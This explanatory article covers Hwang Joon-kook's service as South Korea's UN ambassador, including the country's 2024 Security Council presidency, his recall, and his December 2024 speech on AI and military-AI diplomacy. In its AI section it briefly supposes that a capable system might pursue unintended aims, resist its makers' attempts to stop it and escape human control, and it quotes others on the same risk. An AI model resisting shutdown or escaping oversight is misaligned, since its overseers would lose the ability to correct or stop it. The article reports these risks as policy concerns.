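At the meeting on 12 June, China and Russia called for a vote on whether it should go ahead. The official record, the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024), lists 12 votes in favour and two against, with Mozambique abstaining. The meeting went ahead because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions such as adopting an agenda. It does apply to substantive decisions, which is why 13 votes had failed to save the Panel of Experts in March. China or Russia could also have vetoed a referral of North Korea to the International Criminal Court, which Türk asked the Council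 to make and a UN inquiry had recommended ten years earlier.

Before the vote, Britain pointed out that Russia had called meetings about human rights in Ukraine. The Russian delegate, Vasily Nebenzia, replied that those meetings concerned the causes of the war, which he said included the oppression of Russian speakers. His reply conceded that a government's treatment of people inside its borders could be the Security Council's business if it led to conflict, so Russia was disputing only whether North Korea's treatment of its people did so. Algeria voted for the meeting because any member may request one on an existing agenda item, but said that human rights belonged in the Human Rights Council.

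Hwang shared presiding duties that day with a colleague, Sangjin Kim. Before the meeting, he read out a statement on behalf of a group of countries and the European Union, as Radio Free Asia's *UN Security Council discusses North Korean human rights* (2024) reported. He also spoke for South Korea during the meeting. According to KEI's *South Korea Heads UN Security Council Discussion on North Korea Human Rights*, he called North Korea a "two-headed chariot" driven by nuclear weapons and human rights violations, and said, "If human rights violations stop, nuclear weapons development will also stop."

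This went well beyond his argument about money. Forced labour helps pay for the weapons, but North Korea has other sources of income, including arms sales to Russia, and governments with far better human rights records have built nuclear weapons too. Hwang also argued that the ruling family feared what its people would do if they learned about the outside world, and cited severe punishments for watching South Korean dramas. On that view, a North Korea that respected its people's rights would have a different government, which might give up the weapons. This prediction about political change may be right, but the evidence on forced labour does little to support it.

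The main event of the presidency was a debate on cyber threats on 20 June. Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul, who had been Permanent Representative from 2016 to 2019, came to New York to chair it. Before the debate, Hwang promoted it and signed the *Concept note for the Security Council high-level open debate* (2024), which introduced the subject to other countries. In PassBlue's *Cybersecurity Threats to Global Peace Top South Korea’s Agenda* (2024), he said that South Korea would spend its whole term building consensus for a larger Council role in cybersecurity.

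Almost 70 speakers took part, according to the United Nations. Cho said that the Council "must not bury its head in the sand" and cited North Korea as an example of the danger. Even the most prominent of the four campaign pledges therefore involved North Korea, Seoul's main concern. The turnout showed wide interest in the subject, but countries can speak in an open debate without agreeing to anything.

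During its presidency, South Korea also handled Council business it had not chosen. On 10 June the Council adopted an American resolution on a ceasefire in Gaza, and three days later it adopted a British one on the siege of El Fasher, in Sudan. Each passed by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining.

### Recall and succession

Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly voted it down within hours and impeached him 11 days later. Hwang stayed in his post and spoke at a Council meeting on artificial intelligence later that month. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the election on 3 June.

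Around the end of that month, the new government recalled its ambassadors from several major posts. The Asia Business Daily (2025) reported that Hwang was among them, along with the ambassadors to Britain and France. New South Korean governments customarily ask all ambassadors to offer their resignations, and they usually replace those whom the last president appointed from outside the diplomatic service. Hwang had been a career diplomat, but Yoon had brought him back from retirement after he worked on Yoon's campaign. His recall is therefore not evidence that the government was dissatisfied with his work. He left in July, with almost six months of South Korea's Council term remaining. Searches found no publications or public statements by him since then.

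South Korea then had no Permanent Representative for about two months, although it was still on the Council and was due to hold the presidency again in September. Lee appointed Cha Jihoon in the middle of that month. Cha presented his credentials on 18 September, according to *Presentation of credentials* (2025) by the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea to the UN.

Cha was a lawyer with little diplomatic experience. He had trained in the same year as Lee at the state institute for judges and lawyers, and joined the team defending Lee against an election-law charge in 2020. The Korea Times' *President’s pick for new envoy to UN raises eyebrows* quoted Kim Gunn, an opposition lawmaker and former diplomat, who called the appointment "irresponsible" and said that even career diplomats found the job extremely difficult. Both Hwang and Cha had personal or political ties to the president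 who appointed them, but the stronger objection to Cha was his inexperience, which did not apply to Hwang.

The comparison came up again in October 2026, when members of the National Assembly questioned Cha in New York. Han Dong-hoon, of the conservative People Power Party, said that Cha's predecessor had made 11 statements or other moves about North Korean provocations in a year and Cha only two, according to Financial News (2026), a Seoul business daily. Cha replied that South Korea had been on the Council under his predecessor. This explains part of the gap, since Council members have far more occasions to speak and South Korea's term ended three and a half months after Cha arrived. But another lawmaker pointed out that Cha had started with both a Council seat and the Council presidency, and asked why he had not pushed for meetings on the North's missile launches then. Ambassadors also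 speak on instructions, and Hwang's came from a president who wanted North Korea condemned as often as possible. The gap therefore reflects the two governments' policies at least as much as the two men's diligence.

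## What he told the Security Council about artificial intelligence

On 19 December 2024 the United States, which held the Security Council presidency that month, convened the Council's second formal meeting on artificial intelligence. Britain had convened the first in July 2023, before South Korea joined the Council, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, chaired the December meeting. Secretary-General António Guterres spoke first, followed by two computer scientists, Yann LeCun of Meta and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. Hwang spoke for South Korea about halfway through. The Council had no resolution before it, so members could speak freely without committing themselves to anything.

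### The speech

Hwang's speech fills about a page of the official record, the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024). He began by calling AI an "ultimate enabling technology" with "multiplier effects for all elements of national power". An enabling technology improves many other activities, as electricity did. A country's power depends on its armed forces, economy, science and intelligence services, and AI could strengthen all of them at once. Hwang therefore called its potential effect on peace and security "immeasurable". He left the benefits mostly to earlier speakers such as Guterres, who had mentioned using AI to find landmines and predict where disasters would displace people.

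Hwang said that AI could worsen cyberattacks and the spread of weapons of mass destruction in the hands of "irresponsible actors such as North Korea", which was stealing cryptocurrency to pay for its weapons. There was evidence for the thefts. South Korea had told the First Committee that autumn that thieves took over $8.5 billion in cryptocurrency worldwide between 2021 and 2023, and that the Panel of Experts' final report linked such thefts to illegal weapons programmes. Hwang offered no evidence that North Korea had used AI in the thefts. He was predicting, reasonably, that a government already stealing online would steal more with better tools. South Korea had also brought a broad subject back to North Korea at the cyber debate in June 2024. Hwang added that AI could spread false information or help to guard against it.

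After listing South Korea's own initiatives, Hwang made three recommendations:

1. People should keep AI ethical and "human-centred" from design to use, and follow international law, including the UN Charter, humanitarian law (the rules of war) and human rights law.
2. Governments should turn agreed principles into practice, starting with those that a summit in Seoul had adopted for military AI three months earlier.
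3. Governments, companies, universities and civil society should share information and strategies, because no country or organisation could govern AI alone. South Korea would start programmes in 2025 to help other countries build up their expertise.

He then cited *Genesis*, Henry Kissinger's last book, for the idea that AI could challenge the whole international system, even the "Westphalian system". In that system, each state governs its own territory and answers to no higher authority, a principle conventionally dated to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. Hwang did not explain how AI would undermine it.

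Finally, he warned that people might abuse AI, and that danger could also come from AI "being out of human control". He said AI could be unpredictable because its knowledge could be unlimited, its uses "underguided" and its influence unbounded. He called "borderless cooperation by the peoples of the United Nations" the "best hope".

"Out of human control" can mean at least two things. A poorly supervised weapon or military system might pick the wrong target or escalate a crisis. Or a very capable system might pursue aims its makers did not intend and resist their attempts to stop it. The word "underguided" suggests the first meaning, while the references to unlimited knowledge and unbounded influence suggest the second. Hwang did not say which he meant, how likely either was or when it might happen.

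### The summits and the resolution on military AI

The speech was mostly about the initiatives Hwang listed. South Korea had made itself a leader in diplomacy on military AI over the previous two years, mainly through REAIM (Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain), a series of summits it started with the Netherlands. The first took place in The Hague in February 2023. Singapore, Kenya and Britain joined the two countries as hosts of the second, in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024.

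The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024) reports that the organisers invited 2,000 participants from 90 countries, including officers, officials, academics and arms manufacturers. Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul told them that AI was emerging as "our strategist, field commander and soldier". Models of South Korea's new fighter jet were on display. The United States and China attended, but the hosts did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

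The summit ended with the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding statement that describes how AI might affect peace and security and sets out principles for its responsible military use. China did not support it, but sixty-three states did, according to the text of a South Korean speech, *First Committee of the 79th Session of the UN General Assembly*.

Summit organizers can choose whom to invite, which makes agreement easier but gives the countries left out a reason to reject the result. South Korea and the Netherlands therefore took the subject to the General Assembly, where those countries could vote too. They had been preparing a resolution since early 2024, according to the South Korean Foreign Ministry's *ROK-led Resolution on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain Adopted* (2024). The Assembly had already adopted an American and a Chinese resolution on civilian AI that year, but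 none on military AI.

The First Committee approved the draft on 6 November by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against it, as recorded in the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239 on 24 December, five days after Hwang's speech, by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to its voting record.

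The UN General Assembly resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024) required little of the countries that voted for it. Members affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage, from early design to decommissioning. They encouraged one another to study its effects, hold discussions and help developing countries voluntarily. The preamble mentions the risks of an arms race, miscalculation and escalation, and the need for safeguards on "human judgment and control over the use of force". The resolution gave only the Secretary-General a definite task, which was to collect the views of states and other organisations and report within a year. His report was to focus on matters other than lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, because a group of government experts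 in Geneva was already discussing those.

### Other speakers at the meeting

Guterres went much further than Hwang. He said AI was eroding human control over the use of force, and that armed forces had reportedly already used algorithms in life-and-death decisions. He repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and wanted new prohibitions and restrictions in place by 2026. Ecuador, Mozambique and Algeria also asked for binding rules on military AI. Ecuador raised the possibility of an international regulator for the physical products that AI depends on, and showed interest in a scientific panel like the one on climate change.

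Hwang did not propose a ban, a treaty or a new Council body. He also did not mention keeping nuclear weapons under human control, although Guterres, Blinken and China's ambassador all did, and he had spent much of his career working on nuclear weapons issues.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed with the premise of Hwang's warning. He said there was "no evidence" that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He argued that existing systems could not really reason or plan. He expected machines to surpass human intelligence eventually, probably within a decade or two, but said they would "remain under our control" because guardrails would shape their behaviour the way inviolable laws would shape people's.

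LeCun's account of what AI could not do was soon out of date. His prediction about control depends on whether developers can build guardrails that hold in systems more capable than they are, and he did not tell the Council how they would do so. Nine months later another prominent computer scientist, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, told the Council that nobody yet knew how to control even existing advanced systems reliably. At the earlier meeting, Hwang thanked both scientists who spoke, then in effect contradicted LeCun without addressing his argument.

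The two also differed on misuse, though neither pointed it out. LeCun wanted companies to release their most general models freely, and asked governments not to hinder this. Anyone can download such a model, including the North Korean hackers Hwang was worried about, and the company cannot recall it. South Korea later called in writing for "robust control and security measures" to keep harmful military AI away from irresponsible actors. Free release makes this harder, although it also lets outside researchers look for faults and makes poorer countries less dependent on a few companies.

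Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, spoke straight after Hwang. He agreed that people must not let AI "dominate human beings and human values", but said the Council was the wrong place to discuss AI and it was too early to set rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use it. Because Russia had a veto, the Council was unlikely to adopt any rules Hwang might have proposed.

### How far the recommendations address loss of control

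The first recommendation, to follow international law, deals mainly with misuse and carelessness. A government that takes the law seriously will test a weapon before using it and keep a trained person in charge, which makes some accidents less likely. But a legal duty to control a system is of little use once the system has escaped control. North Korea, the one offender Hwang named, was already violating the Council's resolutions.

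The principles agreed in Seoul could also prevent some accidents by making sure operators understand a system's output and can overrule it. But they apply only to armed forces, and resolution 79/239 expressly excludes civilian AI. Private companies build the most capable AI systems, so if the danger is a system too capable for its makers to control, it may well arise where neither text applies.

The South Korean initiative closest to that problem was the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. At the summit, 16 companies made a voluntary promise not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks within limits they had set themselves. Hwang mentioned the summit and its government declaration but not this promise.

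Sharing information is more useful against loss of control. An uncontrolled system could do damage in many countries, and governments that tell one another about accidents and failed tests have a better chance of noticing a problem early. But armed forces keep their systems secret, and companies guard their best models from competitors. Hwang did not suggest how to persuade either to disclose more, or how to check that they had. He gave a good reason for cooperation but did not say what countries should agree to do if a system became dangerous, or who would have the authority to shut it down.

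A short speech in a general debate could not have settled all this, but the lack of stronger proposals also reflected South Korean policy, which the government set out in its 2025 written views for the Secretary-General's report. It called legally binding instruments on military AI "premature" until countries had a shared understanding of responsible use, and wanted discussions to proceed "incrementally". It also warned that too much attention to risk could stifle innovation. Its firmest demand was for human control over actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons.

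South Korea had practical reasons to be cautious about strict limits, which could have restricted its own forces while North Korea, its heavily armed neighbour, ignored them. Its defence ministry had set up a high-level committee on data and AI in 2024 and an AI policy team in 2025. Hwang's warning about control would justify tighter rules than his government was prepared to accept.

### The UN process after Hwang left

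South Korea held the Council presidency again in September 2025, two months after Hwang's recall, and used it to hold a third formal meeting on AI, which President Lee Jae-myung chaired on 24 September. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Lee compared AI to a tiger cub that might become a companion or a predator, an image borrowed from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. He said that if AI were to "escape human control", the result would be a dystopia of disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks. Those are mostly things that people do with AI, so Lee blurred Hwang's distinction between abuse and loss of control. Like Hwang, he asked for common norms and cooperation without proposing a ban.

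Bengio was more specific than either of them. He said that AI might come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", and that governments should plan for this even if it was unlikely. He supported international "red lines" and called for technology to verify that countries were keeping their agreements, as inspectors do with nuclear material. Hwang had not recommended anything similar.

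South Korea and the Netherlands brought a second resolution to the First Committee that autumn, with 64 co-sponsors. The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, it provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, including a three-day meeting. South Korea's delegate had described the exchanges as part of a "step by step process".

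This time the United States voted against, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. The Trump administration had taken office in January, and its representative had told Council members in April that restricting AI development would "paralyze" a promising technology. South Korea had kept its demands modest partly to attract wide support, and most countries did support it, but it lost the backing of the United States, its main ally and a leading developer of military AI.

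The process was still going on in late 2026. The UN adopted the South Korean–Dutch resolution for the third year in a row, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). In October the UN was also launching a new initiative on military AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

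Countries meeting in Geneva agreed in November to develop rules on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). That is two years later than the date Guterres had given the Council. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from the United States and Russia weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether the rules will be binding.

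### Whose views Hwang expressed

An ambassador speaks for a government, and diplomats at the mission or officials in Seoul usually draft or check a Council speech. The ambassador may have anything from a free hand to almost no say. The National Assembly had impeached Yoon five days before the December 2024 meeting, and Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, who had been Hwang's ambassador in Washington, was acting president. The government's policy on AI predated the crisis and continued after it.

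Most of the speech repeated that policy. South Korea's written views of 2025 also describe AI as an "enabling technology" and call for human-centred AI, compliance with international law and help for developing countries. The closing warning is more likely to be Hwang's own, because the written views discuss malfunctions and misuse but do not warn so broadly about AI escaping control. But a speechwriter could have written it, and Lee, from the opposing party, used similar language the following year.

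Searches found no other speech by Hwang on AI, so there is little else to check his opinion against. The published text of South Korea's First Committee speech in October 2024 does not name the speaker, and the UN's summary of the later session refers only to "the delegate for the Republic of Korea". Ambassadors often leave committee work to colleagues, so there is no good reason to attribute either statement to him.

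South Korea also helped Greece and France organise an informal Council meeting on AI on 4 April 2025, according to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Hwang was still Permanent Representative, but his deputy spoke. In the United Nations' automatic transcript, the deputy said that "fears of an AI apocalypse" had often dominated earlier discussions, and that countries had since reached a more balanced view. He said AI was "neither inherently catastrophic nor entirely benign" and needed a different approach from traditional arms control.

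The deputy's remarks do not strictly contradict Hwang's, since a danger can be serious without being inevitable. But the mission stressed a "potentially boundless threat" in December and played down such fears less than four months later. The change may reflect different speakers, or only the theme of the April meeting, which was how to use AI for peace. Either way, the December speech is weak evidence of what Hwang privately believed about the risk.
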